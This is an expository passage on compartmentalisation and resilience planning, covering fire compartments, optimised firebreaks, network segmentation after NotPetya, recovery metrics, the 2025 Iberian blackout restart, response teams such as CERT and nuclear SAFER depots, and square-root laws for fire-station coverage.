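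The best number of compartments varies with the square root of the chance of fire, so a bad forecast raises the total cost only moderately. If the true chance is 20 per cent, the best number is 20 compartments, at a total cost of $2 million. An owner who built ten, based on an estimate of 5 per cent, faces a cost of $2.5 million, which is 25 per cent more than the best design but far less than the $20 million of an undivided warehouse. The extra cost is also 25 per cent if the true chance is a quarter of the estimate.

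This assumes that the walls always hold. Let f be the probability that a wall fails during the fire and the owner loses everything. The expected share of the goods lost in a fire is then

f + (1 − f)/n

| Chance that a wall fails | 5 compartments | 10 compartments | 20 compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 1 per cent | 20.8% | 10.9% | 6.0% |
| 10 per cent | 28% | 19% | 14.5% |

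The share cannot fall below f, however many compartments the owner builds. Common-cause failure limits the reliability of several barriers in the same way. With f at 10 per cent, the warehouse with ten compartments costs a total of $1.45 million, of which $0.5 million comes from wall failures that more compartments would not prevent. Doubling the number of compartments would raise the total by $275,000. Halving f would lower it by $225,000, so the owner should pay up to that amount for better doors and seals before building any more walls.

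Using a single value of f is also a simplification, because the chance that the walls fail depends on the size of the event. On the *Titanic*, that chance was close to zero for a hole spanning two compartments and 1 for a hole spanning five.

### Highly optimised tolerance

In the warehouse model, a fire is equally likely to start anywhere. An owner who knows where fires usually start can do better by making the compartments there smaller. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle studied what happens when designers fully optimise a system in this way, and called the result "highly optimised tolerance".

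*Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 2000) models a forest as a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each either empty or holding a tree. A spark lands on one square, and if that square holds a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. When trees are placed at random, the yield rises with the number of trees up to a critical density. Beyond that, most of the trees form one connected mass, a single spark can burn nearly all of it, and the yield falls towards zero.

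Carlson and Doyle then used a computer to plant trees one at a time, always on the square that most increased the expected yield given where sparks were likely to fall. Yields rose above 0.9, and the result was a dense forest divided into compact patches by lines of empty squares. The patches were smaller where sparks were more common.

These forests were fragile in two ways that random ones were not. A single tree planted in a firebreak let fire spread to the next patch. And if sparks began to fall evenly across the grid, large fires became more common than small ones, because most sparks landed in the large patches where sparks had previously been rare.

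A smaller example, with invented figures, shows how the trade-off works. A strip of forest is 120 kilometres long, its northern half gets 90 per cent of the sparks, and the forester can afford 15 firebreaks, which divide the strip into 16 patches. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, proved that along a strip the best patch length is inversely proportional to the square root of the local frequency of sparks. Sparks are nine times as frequent in the north, so patches there should be a third as long: 12 patches of 5 kilometres in the north and four of 15 kilometres in the south. The table compares the average length of forest that burns under this layout and under 16 equal patches of 7.5 kilometres.

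| Share of sparks in the north | Breaks placed for the forecast | Evenly spaced breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 6 km | 7.5 km |
| 50 per cent | 10 km | 7.5 km |
| 10 per cent | 14 km | 7.5 km |

The tailored layout saves 1.5 kilometres if the forecast is right and loses 6.5 if the pattern reverses. It is the better choice only if the north gets more than 75 per cent of the sparks. Even spacing does not depend on the forecast. It is also safer against an arsonist, who would look for the longest patch, much as other attackers move to the least defended target.

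Newman and colleagues argue that maximising the average yield is a mistake even when the forecast is perfect, because it leaves a few very large patches that will sometimes burn. They repeated the calculation for a forester who considers a loss twice as large to be more than twice as bad. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900 for moderate caution and to 0.888 for strong caution, and there was no longer any chance of losing the whole forest. They conjecture that the cautious design would also suffer less from gaps in the breaks and from a changed pattern of sparks, since its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this. They note that caution could reduce the average yield more in other models.

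Neither model is a guide to real forests, as Carlson and Doyle acknowledge of theirs. In the two-dimensional version of the model, fires at least four times as large are about eight times as rare. In the records of real fires that Newman and colleagues cite, they appear to be only about half as common, so large fires are far more frequent than the model predicts. *Integrating Wildfire Risk into Robust Forest Management Optimization* (2026) used a more realistic simulation of 30-year periods under two climate scenarios. It chose combinations of management regimes based on their results in the extreme cases, from no fire to very severe fire, without representing every fire in between. The chosen combinations were more robust in both good and bad conditions. This supports designing for a range of outcomes instead of the expected one, although the study examined how to manage the trees, not where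 to cut firebreaks.

### Springtails, malware and dikes

Ecologists suggested in the 1970s that a network whose members interact mostly within separate groups, or modules, would contain damage better than an evenly connected one. Experimental evidence was lacking for decades, according to Sales-Pardo (2017). Gilarranz and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact in experimental metapopulations*, using linked local populations of springtails, which are tiny soil animals. When they disturbed one population in a highly modular network, the damage stayed within that population's module.

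The team also analysed a mathematical model of the same system. Without disturbance, the more modular networks supported fewer animals in total, but even a small local disturbance offset this disadvantage because the modules protected most of the other populations. The experiment is good evidence that modules can contain damage, since the researchers caused the damage and could trace it. However, it covers only one species in a laboratory.

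Weak divisions between compartments may achieve little. *Fragmented social networks promote complex behavioural contagions over infectious disease spread* describes earlier work by Sah and colleagues on disease in animal groups. Infection was lowest in the most divided networks, but division made a pronounced difference only when it was very strong. Dense contact inside a group can also speed up spread within it.

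The NotPetya attack of June 2017 showed how far damage can spread through connected computers. Attackers hid a destructive program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread between machines through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already repaired. It also took administrators' passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, so up-to-date machines were infected too. The Danish shipping company Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million, and its chairman said that staff had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. One copy of the data that controlled access to the network survived in Ghana, reportedly because a power cut had disconnected it at the time, isolating it as a deliberate barrier would have.

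Network segmentation divides a company's machines into groups and lets only necessary traffic pass between them. NotPetya shows why protecting passwords matters as much as separating the segments. In an invented example, a company has 20 equal segments, and 30 per cent of them contain a machine holding a password that works everywhere. By the formula for leaky walls, an infection that starts in a random segment destroys 33.5 per cent of the machines on average. Doubling the number of segments to 40 only reduces this to 31.8 per cent, while keeping 20 segments and cutting the share with such a password to 2 per cent reduces it to 6.9 per cent. A single case like Maersk's cannot show how much segmentation would have saved, but the priority of removing these passwords over adding segments does not depend on the exact values.

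When a river in the Netherlands rises above what a dike can hold, or the dike breaks, the whole area behind it may flood. STOWA's *Robustness of fresh water* (2012), a fact sheet by Marjolein Mens and Marjolijn Haasnoot, calls such a flood disproportionate because a slightly higher river causes a much greater loss. It lists inner dikes that divide the land into compartments among the measures that help an area cope with a flood. It gives no damage figures for them, but reports a study of the IJssel valley that calculated the damage from many flood waves and breach locations. In that study, widening the river improved robustness more than raising the dikes did, because less water then enters the land during a flood. The study also favoured dikes that water can overflow without breaking them.

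Inner dikes, like the *Titanic*'s bulkheads, concentrate the water they confine. If 10 million cubic metres of water pour through a breach into an area of 10 square kilometres, they cover it to a depth of one metre. An inner dike that confines the same water to a quarter of the area makes it four metres deep. Fewer houses flood, but the people in them are much more likely to drown, so an owner who divides land against floods has to plan how to get people out of the compartment that fills. Fire and malware are different because they grow by spreading, so a barrier that contains them also limits their growth, whereas an inner dike doesn't reduce the volume of floodwater.

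### What the walls cost

Compartments in a divided system cannot share their reserves. Suppose nine hospitals each use 100 units of blood a week on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and each keeps a reserve of two standard deviations. Together they hold 360 spare units. If their needs vary independently, a high week at one often coincides with a low week at another, and the standard deviation of the total is only 60. A common store would then need a reserve of 120 units, a third as much, for the same level of safety.

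In general, dividing a fixed total need among n independent compartments multiplies the total reserve required by √n. If the reserve for the undivided warehouse would cost $300,000, the expression to minimise becomes qV/n + kn + 0.3√n, in millions of dollars, and the best number of compartments falls from ten to seven. A link between compartments that people can open and close preserves some of the benefit of sharing. The *Titanic*'s emergency generators, for example, could draw steam from any of three boiler rooms.

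Dividing a system into compartments also slows cooperation. Some useful behaviours spread only when several contacts have adopted them, and the same review of animal networks reports that these spread best at intermediate levels of division, well below the level that best stops disease. In organisations the harm can be severe. US rules in the 1990s separated intelligence officers from criminal investigators, partly to protect court cases. In August 2001 the FBI kept an experienced criminal investigator out of its search for one of the men who carried out the 11 September hijackings two weeks later. The commission that investigated the attacks concluded that the officials involved had misunderstood the rules, which were less strict than they believed. Unclear rules may lead people to share less than they are allowed to.

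A forgotten link between compartments is the most dangerous flaw, because the owner pays for the walls and does not get the protection. The United States Senate inquiry into the *Titanic* found that water came up through an open hatch above the mail room. On modern ships, many pipes and ducts cross bulkheads, and British guidance for surveyors limits how much water these may carry between compartments. In a ship up to 150 metres long, the pipes that can leak between any two compartments may have a combined opening of no more than 710 square millimetres, equivalent to a hole about three centimetres across. Surveyors can find pipes on a drawing, but it will not show shared passwords, a common supplier or a technician who works in every building. To find these links, an owner has to cut off one compartment deliberately and see what stops working in the others.

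## Resilience planning

Walls between compartments limit the damage, but somebody still has to pump out the flooded compartment, replace what the water ruined and keep the organisation running in the meantime. Resilience planning means deciding in advance how to do this. Much of a recovery plan works whatever caused the loss. For example, a plan to move staff to another building can be used after a fire, a flood or a gas leak.

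### From Holling to Wildavsky

In 1973 the ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished an ecosystem's stability, its ability to return to its old equilibrium after a disturbance, from its resilience, its ability to absorb a disturbance without turning into a different kind of system. A resilient ecosystem may never settle down. One of Holling's examples was the forests of eastern Canada, where outbreaks of an insect called the spruce budworm periodically kill most of the mature fir trees. The numbers of insects and trees swing widely, but the forest persists. Holling warned that managers who hold a system steady may leave it less able to survive a shock. He later called the return to a steady state "engineering resilience" and the capacity to stay in the same regime "ecological resilience", as Homayounfar, Muneepeerakul and colleagues (2018) recount in *Linking resilience and robustness and uncovering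 their trade-offs in coupled infrastructure systems*. Recovery plans mostly aim at engineering resilience.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied the idea to public policy. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent dangers before they appear, with resilience, which overcomes them afterwards. Most possible dangers never occur, so guarding against all of them is very expensive, and it uses up the resources people would need to respond to a danger nobody had guarded against. He recommended guarding against only the most likely or most serious dangers and relying on variety for the rest, for example by not depending on a single source of energy.

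Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm can think of 50 dangers, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing $10 million of damage. Blocking one danger costs $500,000 and saves an expected $200,000, so blocking all 50 would waste money. A general reserve of spare equipment and trained staff costs $2 million and halves the damage from any of them, which saves an expected $5 million. The reserve may also help with dangers the firm didn't think of. But if the firm learns that one danger has a 50 per cent chance of happening, it should pay to block that one.

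In the chapter *Anticipation versus resilience*, Wildavsky held that resilience is a worse strategy than anticipation only when people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and act on that knowledge. His 1988 book *Searching for Safety* accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, and the 1979 letter concedes that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond.

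These conditions apply better to precautions against a particular event, such as closing a port before a storm, than to design changes. The raised plaza at Harrison, for example, worked without a forecast of Ida. An owner who can redesign the system therefore has more use for anticipation than Wildavsky's list implies. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, also doubts that resilience is especially suited to such threats, and finds the two approaches about equal.

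### Measuring lost function

In 2003 the earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a measure of how much an event costs a community or a system. They plot function over time, as a percentage of its normal level, and take the area between full function and the recovery curve:

loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt

Q(t) is the level of function at time t, and the integral runs from the event to full recovery. If function drops immediately and recovers in a straight line, the area is a triangle, so the loss is half the depth of the drop times the length of the recovery. If function falls to 40 per cent and recovers over 10 days, the loss is 0.6 × 10 ÷ 2, or 3 days of full function. If it falls to 80 per cent and recovers over 15 days, the loss is 0.2 × 15 ÷ 2, or 1.5 days.

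Bruneau's group described resilience through "four Rs". In their usage, robustness makes the drop in function smaller, rapidity shortens the recovery, and redundancy and resourcefulness are means to those ends. Measuring the drop and the recovery time together, in days of lost function, lets an owner compare quite different purchases. In the 10-day case, finishing one day sooner would save 0.3 days of function, and keeping function at 50 per cent instead of 40 would save half a day.

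The loss also depends on the shape of the curve. If function stays at 40 per cent for the whole 10 days and then returns all at once, the loss is 6 days, not 3. Restoring the most useful things first can therefore greatly reduce the loss, even if the last repair finishes no earlier.

The measure treats one day of complete failure as equal to ten days at 90 per cent function. In a hospital, the complete failure may kill patients, while the partial loss may only postpone routine operations. An owner can account for this difference by setting a minimum level of function or by giving deep losses extra weight.

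The owner also has to choose which measure of performance to plot. A water company could use the number of working pipes, the share of demand it meets, or the quality of the water. These measures can differ widely after the same event, since a single broken main may leave 99 per cent of the pipes intact but half the customers without water.

A recovery curve describes one event, but planners want to know how a design would cope with many. In 2016 Alexander Ganin and colleagues simulated random disruptions to networks and averaged the resulting recovery curves. Their resilience score is the area under the average curve divided by the area for an undisturbed network, so a score of 1 means no loss. Their robustness score is the lowest point of the average curve.

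In one of their models, the components form layers, and each component needs a supplier in another layer. The team varied how many spare supply links the components had, how likely a component was to switch successfully when its supplier failed, and how long repairs took. Resilience rose quickly when the team added links and improved switching together, but improving only one soon stopped helping. Suppose, for example, that half the components have a spare supplier and each of these switches successfully half the time. Only 25 per cent of components then survive the loss of their main supplier. Giving every component a spare supplier raises this to 50 per cent, but adding more links does not help until switching improves.

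A second model covered networks that depend on each other. Across the two models, designers could reach the same resilience or robustness with different mixes of redundancy, repair time and backup supplies. The team also applied the layered model to the Linux operating system, but most of the networks were artificial. The results are therefore better evidence of how these measures interact than of how much they would help a real system.

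### Contents of a plan

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2010 *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* describes how to write a recovery plan. The guide covers computer systems, but most of its steps also suit a port or a hospital.

Planners begin by ranking the organisation's functions. They find out which equipment, data and people each function needs and how the harm from an interruption grows over time. Listing these dependencies can change the ranking, because everything else may depend on a seemingly minor system, such as the one that checks passwords.

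Planners then set time limits. The maximum tolerable downtime is how long the organisation can manage without a function. The recovery time objective is the target for getting the equipment running again, and it has to be shorter because staff need time afterwards to check the data and catch up. The recovery point objective limits how much recent data the organisation can tolerate losing. If a benefits agency cannot go more than three days without paying claims, and its staff can re-enter up to 12 hours of lost claims in a day, it needs its equipment back within two days and has to copy its data at least every 12 hours.

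Shorter recovery targets cost more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ability to recover within t hours costs $320,000 ÷ t a year, and that an outage happens once every two years and costs $10,000 an hour. The expected yearly cost is then 320,000/t + 5,000t, which is lowest at 8 hours. The best target varies inversely with the square root of the outage frequency, so, as with the number of compartments in the warehouse, a bad forecast of the frequency raises the expected cost only moderately.

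Spares and backups make the targets achievable. Under the US guide, a system of low importance can rely on a "cold" site, which has space and power but no computers. A more important one needs a "warm" site with some equipment in place, and the most important need a "hot" site that is ready to take over. Copies are useful only if the event that destroys the originals can't reach them. A power cut in Ghana preserved one copy of Maersk's network data by taking it offline. Outside computing, spares matter most for parts that take a long time to replace, such as large transformers, which manufacturers usually build to order.

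Manual fallback covers the period until the equipment is working again. A clinic can record patients on paper, and a port can let lorries through using a printed list. This usually works only for a short time and at a reduced rate. Someone must also have printed the forms and taught the newer staff how to use them.

The plan also has to give the order of restart. If one crew restores functions one at a time, the loss under the area measure is smallest when the crew works in order of function restored per hour, highest first, a rule Wayne Smith proved for factory scheduling in 1956. Suppose payments make up 50 per cent of an agency's function and take 6 hours to restore, the website makes up 30 per cent and takes 2 hours, and the archive makes up 20 per cent and takes 4. Restoring them adds about 8, 15 and 5 percentage points an hour, respectively. Starting with the website, then payments,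 then the archive loses the equivalent of 7 hours of full function, compared with 7.8 for starting with payments, the largest. Dependencies override the rule. If the other two systems need the archive, it has to come first, and the smallest possible loss rises to 8.6 hours.

Someone must have the authority to activate the plan, and staff need a contact list they can use when the office phones are down. The guide divides the work after activation into recovery, when staff get the system running, and reconstitution, when they test it, return to normal operation and record what went wrong.

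Exercises check all of this. For systems of low importance, the guide accepts a tabletop discussion. For more important ones, staff have to restore a system from its backups, and for the most important they have to move work to the alternate site. Practice matters because the steps of a recovery plan often depend on one another, so one failure can stop the rest. If a plan needs all ten of its steps to work, and each independently works 95 per cent of the time, the whole plan works about 60 per cent of the time. If exercises raise each step's success rate to 99 per cent, the plan works about 90 per cent of the time. Staff revise the plan after every exercise and when equipment or personnel change.

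### Restarting the Iberian grid

The electricity grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, and more than 50 million people lost power. Voltage had begun to rise across Spain, and some power plants disconnected. Those plants had been helping hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and caused more plants to disconnect. The collapse took less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report by a panel of European grid experts.

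The Spanish grid's automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. They disconnect customers when generation falls short, which helps when the frequency is falling but does not lower a high voltage. The Spanish government's investigation, published in June 2025, found that after oscillations began around noon, the grid operator called up one more power station to control the voltage. The station needed an hour and a half to start, and the grid collapsed before it was ready.

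Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls. Operators can bring in power from a neighbouring grid that is still running, or do a "black start" using a few stations that can start by themselves. They energise a line, connect some customers, add enough generation to match, and repeat. This creates separate "islands" of supply, which the operators then join. An island can collapse if its generation stops matching its demand.

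Spain and Portugal combined these methods differently. According to Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), Spain began with power from France and Morocco and added black starts at some of its own plants. Portugal began with two black-start plants and later received help from Spain. Spain had eight black-start islands running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025).

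| Time | Stage of the restart |
|---|---|
| 28 April, 12:33 | Both grids collapse |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 18:36 | Spain sends power to Portugal over a first line |
| 29 April, 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete again |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete again |
| 07:00 | Spain has 99.95 per cent of supply back |
| 14:36 | Spain's operator ends the state of emergency |

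If supply in Spain had recovered in a straight line from 12:33 to 07:00 the next day, the country would have lost the equivalent of a little over nine hours of full supply, and each hour cut from the restart would have reduced that loss by half an hour.

The panel attributed the speed of the recovery to thorough restoration procedures, fallback strategies and the commitment of everyone involved, as pv Europe reports. Many of its members work for grid operators, though, and nobody knows how long an unplanned restart would have taken. Still, the defence plans were designed for a shortage of generation when the actual problem was rising voltage, whereas the restart plans assumed only that the grid was dead.

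This supports Wildavsky's case for resilience, though the blackout was less surprising than it might seem. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by the association of European grid operators, calls it the first of its kind. But the panel also found that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 grid failure in south-east Europe, and its simulations showed that more voltage control in reserve could have prevented the collapse.

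Some planned steps also failed during the restart. According to La Moncloa, several plants that were required to start by themselves could not do so stably and joined only after power reached them from elsewhere. Black-start attempts failed in at least six regions. Some distribution companies could not operate their substations remotely, so crews had to drive to them. Telephone links between control rooms and crews also failed in places. Solar plants that operators could neither monitor nor control made some electrical islands unstable.

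Alternative routes made up for many of these failures. Operators re-energised the six regions from neighbouring ones. On the Portuguese border, a faulty circuit breaker delayed one line for five hours, but six others were already connected. Another line was out for maintenance until 13:39 the next day.

The telephone failures were harder to work around because crews needed telephones to restore the electricity, and some of the telephones needed electricity to work. The panel recommended at least 24 hours of communications that do not rely on public networks, realistic black-start tests at least every three years, and joint training for grid operators and power companies. The Spanish energy regulator, CNMC (2026), also proposed measures for other sectors that depend on electricity. Railways, traffic lights and telecommunications all failed during the blackout, and each needs a recovery plan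 that does not assume electricity is available.

### Vague terms and paper plans

Critics have called resilience a buzzword. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, 2023) mentions one review that lists 28 definitions and another that compares 251. The choice of definition can reverse a decision. Some researchers measure resilience by the speed of recovery, which favours the system that fell to 40 per cent and recovered in 10 days over the one that fell to 80 per cent and needed 15, but on Bruneau's measure the first system is twice as bad as the second.

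Mentges and colleagues respond with a single set of 91 definitions. They treat resilience as a system's ability to deal with disruptions that may be unspecific or unforeseen, and hold that performance curves show how good that ability is. This makes the terms consistent, but a curve can come only from an event that has happened or that somebody thought to simulate, so it is only indirect evidence of how a system would handle surprises. The vagueness does less harm in an actual plan, because an exercise can test a target such as paying claims again within three days of losing the main building, whatever definition of resilience the planners prefer.

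In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke described some disaster plans as "fantasy documents", which organisations write to reassure the public that they can do things nobody knows how to do. His examples include plans for evacuating cities in a nuclear war and for cleaning up large oil spills at sea. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the response took far longer to arrive than planned, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil. Such a plan can be worse than none if it leads officials to approve a risk they would otherwise have refused.

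Clarke's criticism is strongest for tasks that nobody has ever carried out at the planned scale, and weaker for tasks that staff can practise, such as restoring data from a backup. The Iberian restart falls between these cases because the operators knew how to restart a grid, but the black-start capability of some plants existed mainly as a legal obligation. A useful check is to ask when somebody last performed each step, under what conditions, and how long it took. If nobody can answer for an essential step, the owner should not rely on it when deciding how much risk to accept.

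### Losses nobody can restore

Recovery cannot bring back the dead, an extinct species or the only copy of a document. The area measure also handles permanent losses poorly. If function returns only to 90 per cent, the measured loss grows by a tenth of a day every day indefinitely, so the total depends on how far ahead the owner looks. Resilience also does little for a firm that goes bankrupt before its plan is complete. Wildavsky's exception for large-scale harm should therefore cover any harm that its victims cannot recover from, even a small one.

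Planning can make some losses recoverable. For example, a second copy of a document fully replaces the original if it is lost. Planning also limits the losses that follow the first one. After an earthquake, a hospital's generators can keep patients on ventilators alive, although they cannot undo the injuries. The owner has to rely on prevention and containment for the harm that remains.

### Trading robustness against recovery

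Making a system less likely to fail can also make it slower to repair. In a hypothetical example, an overhead power line fails once a year and takes 4 hours to repair, while a buried cable fails once in 10 years and takes 48 hours. The cable is more robust, but its customers lose an average of 4.8 hours of supply a year, compared with 4 for the overhead line, and they lose it in one long outage about every 10 years.

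Homayounfar and colleagues found a related conflict in a mathematical model of a group of providers that maintains shared infrastructure, such as irrigation canals, and taxes its users. A policy sets the tax rate and the share of revenue spent on maintenance. The system collapses if the providers earn too little and leave, or if its equilibrium becomes unstable. Following Holling's ecological sense, the team defined resilience as the distance from the nearer of these two collapse boundaries. They calculated this distance for each policy in 10,000 settings, varying how fast the natural resource renews itself and how much users could earn elsewhere.

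A policy's resilience was its average distance across all settings. Its robustness was the average over only the settings below that mean, so a high score meant that the bad cases were not very bad. No policy scored highest on both measures, and among the best policies, higher resilience always came with lower robustness.

The model is simple and uses no data, and its "robustness" describes how steady the system's resilience is, not how well the system withstands a shock. It therefore does not show that a port with stronger walls will recover more slowly. The policies with high resilience were also in roughly the same region as those with high robustness, so an owner who chooses a policy for one need not do badly on the other. In Ganin's networks, adding redundancy could improve both scores, provided that components could switch to their spares.

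Another conflict is that preventing failures leaves people with little practice in dealing with them. Wildavsky thought that organisations could hardly become resilient without experience of adversity. Staff whose system fails every month know the restart procedure by heart, but after ten years without a failure, the only people who remember it may have retired. Owners can replace some of the lost experience by causing small failures on purpose. The video company Netflix wrote a program, Chaos Monkey, that shuts down the company's working servers at random, so engineers have to build services that survive the loss. Netflix can do this because interrupting a film does little harm. Grid operators cannot black out a city for practice, so they have to test individual power stations and rehearse the rest of the restart in joint exercises.

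## Standing response teams

A recovery plan is useful only if somebody can carry it out, and the people who wrote it may have left by the time it is needed. A response team is a permanent unit whose job is to limit the damage once an event has begun. Unlike a plan, it has trained people on call, working equipment, recent practice and the authority to act.

The internet had no standing response team on 2 November 1988, when a self-copying program, later known as the Morris worm, began spreading through universities and laboratories. Two DARPA scientists, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, led the response for 72 hours, checking and passing on repairs while researchers at several universities analyzed the worm. The worm had clogged the network people needed to discuss it. Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* reports that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts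 Institute of Technology, three miles away. According to FIRST, an international association of response teams, responders also duplicated work and produced conflicting repairs.

DARPA founded the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University 12 days after the worm appeared. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) reasoned that no organisation could employ experts on every kind of computer. The team would instead maintain a network of technical experts, site managers, companies and investigators, and coordinate their work in an emergency.

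Other agencies soon founded teams. The National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* noted that none of the early teams had yet faced an emergency as large as the worm. The teams also had trouble working together across languages, time zones and standards, which led them to form FIRST in 1990. It later grew to more than 300 teams in 68 countries. Scherlis prefers a network of teams to one large team because, he says, nobody would trust a single team enough to share sensitive information with it.

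### From call-out to handover

After the Fukushima accident, American nuclear companies set up two depots of portable reactor equipment, in Memphis and near Phoenix, far enough apart that one disaster should not affect both. *National SAFER Response Centers* (Mundy and Brush, 2014) describes how a response would work.

Suppose an earthquake cuts off a plant's power. The plant's staff rely first on installed equipment, then on portable pumps and generators kept at the site. They also call a duty officer, available at all hours, who starts an automated call-out. Within an hour, staff reach the depots and a control centre in Virginia, which has a back-up in Alabama, and decide which depot will send equipment.

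The control centre then decides how to send the equipment. The schedule allows lorries about 16 hours on the road, or 720 miles at 45 miles an hour, so equipment for more distant plants goes by air. Technicians meanwhile travel to a staging area 25 to 35 miles from the plant, far enough away that telephones are likely to work and close enough for a helicopter to deliver a load without running out of fuel. Staff look for helicopters before they know whether the roads are open. Each item is limited to about 8,000 pounds so that a large commercial helicopter can lift it. The first item should reach the plant within 24 hours of the request.

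Containment begins when the plant's staff connect the new pumps and generators, using couplings standardised across the industry, and keep the reactor core cool. The technicians teach the staff to run the machines and remain on site until the plant releases them, which completes the handover. Much of the speed comes from having a response plan for each plant, signed transport contracts, and draft flight plans ready for urgent approval.

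Mundy and Brush report two demonstrations, one by road to Three Mile Island and one by air to the Surry plant in Virginia. The organisers had already placed a pump at a staging area for each, so neither demonstration covered the whole journey. The organisers timed other steps separately, such as loading an aircraft. Under *Inspection of the Implementation of Mitigation Strategies Order*, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examine the programme every three years, alternating between the depots, so they visit each one only every six years.

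Delivery within 24 hours is useful only if the plant can prevent core damage for that long. At Fukushima Daiichi, it would have come too late for reactor 1, where core damage began within hours, but possibly in time for reactors 2 and 3, where it took more than a day to begin.

### The value of an earlier arrival

Damage often grows while the team is on its way. In a simple model of a wildfire, the edge of the fire lengthens at a steady rate g. Crews arrive after a delay T and clear a firebreak along the edge at a rate c. After working for a time t, they have surrounded the fire when the break is as long as the edge:

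c × t = g × (T + t)

Solving for t gives gT ÷ (c − g). The final length of the edge, c × t, is therefore proportional to the delay, and the burned area is proportional to the square of the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edge grows by 2 kilometres an hour and the crews clear 3 kilometres an hour. If they arrive after half an hour, they need another hour to surround the fire, and its edge is then 3 kilometres long. If they arrive after 15 minutes, the final edge is 1.5 kilometres long and a quarter as much land burns.

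If a strong wind makes a fire's edge grow by 4 kilometres an hour, the same crews never surround the fire, even if they arrive a minute after it starts. Arriving quickly helps only when the team can work faster than the damage spreads. Some events are too fast for any team to stop. The Iberian grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds, so people could help only with the restart.

### The square-root law

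Cities can shorten the delay by building more fire stations. In the late 1960s, after alarms had risen from 116,000 to 227,000 in five years, New York City hired the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to study how to deploy its overstretched fire crews. In *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, Green and Kolesar (2004) recall that Peter Kolesar, one of the researchers, wondered why there was no simple law for the number of stations a city needed. His colleague Edward Blum replied that distance is the square root of area.

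If n available units share a region of area A, each covers an area of A/n. The distance across an area grows with its square root, so

average travel distance = k × √(A/n)

where k is a constant that depends on the street layout and the placing of the stations. Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many units. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, confirmed the relation with theoretical models, simulations and measurements.

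Travel time falls even more slowly than distance. In 1971 the crews of 13 ladder trucks and two chiefs' cars recorded the times and distances of about 2,000 runs with stopwatches and odometers. Kolesar, Walker and Hausner, in *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*, found that on short runs the time increased only with the square root of the distance. Their explanation was that a truck on a short run never reaches cruising speed, because it accelerates for half the trip and then slows down. The fitted formulas, in minutes and miles, were

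time = 2.88 × √distance, for runs up to 0.88 miles

time = 1.35 + 1.53 × distance, for longer runs

Suppose a district has 16 stations and an average run of 0.8 miles, which takes 2 minutes 35 seconds. With 64 stations, the average run would be 0.4 miles and take 1 minute 49 seconds, about 45 seconds less. Halving the original time would require 256 stations.

Earlier detection may save more time than extra stations, and for less money. Suppose the half-hour delay in the invented wildfire consists of 20 minutes before anyone notices the fire and 10 minutes of driving. By the New York formula, four times as many stations would cut the drive to under 6 minutes and the burned area by about a quarter. A camera that showed the smoke 10 minutes sooner would cut the burned area by more than half.

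The square-root law also implies that closing a few stations adds little to the average distance. Closing one of 20 raises it by less than 3 per cent. New York used RAND's analysis when it closed six fire companies and moved seven in 1972, and again when it closed more later in the decade. The firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods challenged the later closures in court and lost. Critics accused the researchers of putting cost-effectiveness above people's safety. The average doesn't show the longer distance to the streets nearest a closed station, and a later model from the project let managers choose between a low citywide average and similar travel times everywhere. Kolesar took part in the work, so his account with Green is an insider's.

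### Simultaneous calls

In the square-root law, n counts only the units that are free, so Kolesar (1975), in *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times*, subtracts the average number of busy engines from the number stationed in a region. If a region has 20 engines and receives 10 alarms an hour, each occupying one engine for half an hour, then on average 5 engines are busy and 15 are free. If alarms triple, only 5 are free, and the average travel distance rises by 73 per cent.

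When every unit is busy, a call gets no response at all. The Danish engineer Agner Erlang worked out how often this happens for telephone exchanges in 1917. Let n be the number of teams and a the load, the average number of calls that would be in progress if every call got a team. Then

share of calls turned away = (aⁿ/n!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ/n!)

Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The terms in the second bracket are proportional to the chances that no team, one team, two teams and so on are busy, so the ratio is the chance that all n teams are busy when a new call arrives. With three teams and a load of one, this chance is (1/6) ÷ (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6), or about 6 per cent. At a load of five it is about 53 per cent.

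| Teams | Load of 1 | Load of 2 | Load of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 21% | 53% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 1.2% | 19% |
| 9 | under 0.001% | 0.02% | 4% |

An owner needs about nine teams to turn away few calls at a load of five. If the usual load is one, about eight of those teams will be idle.

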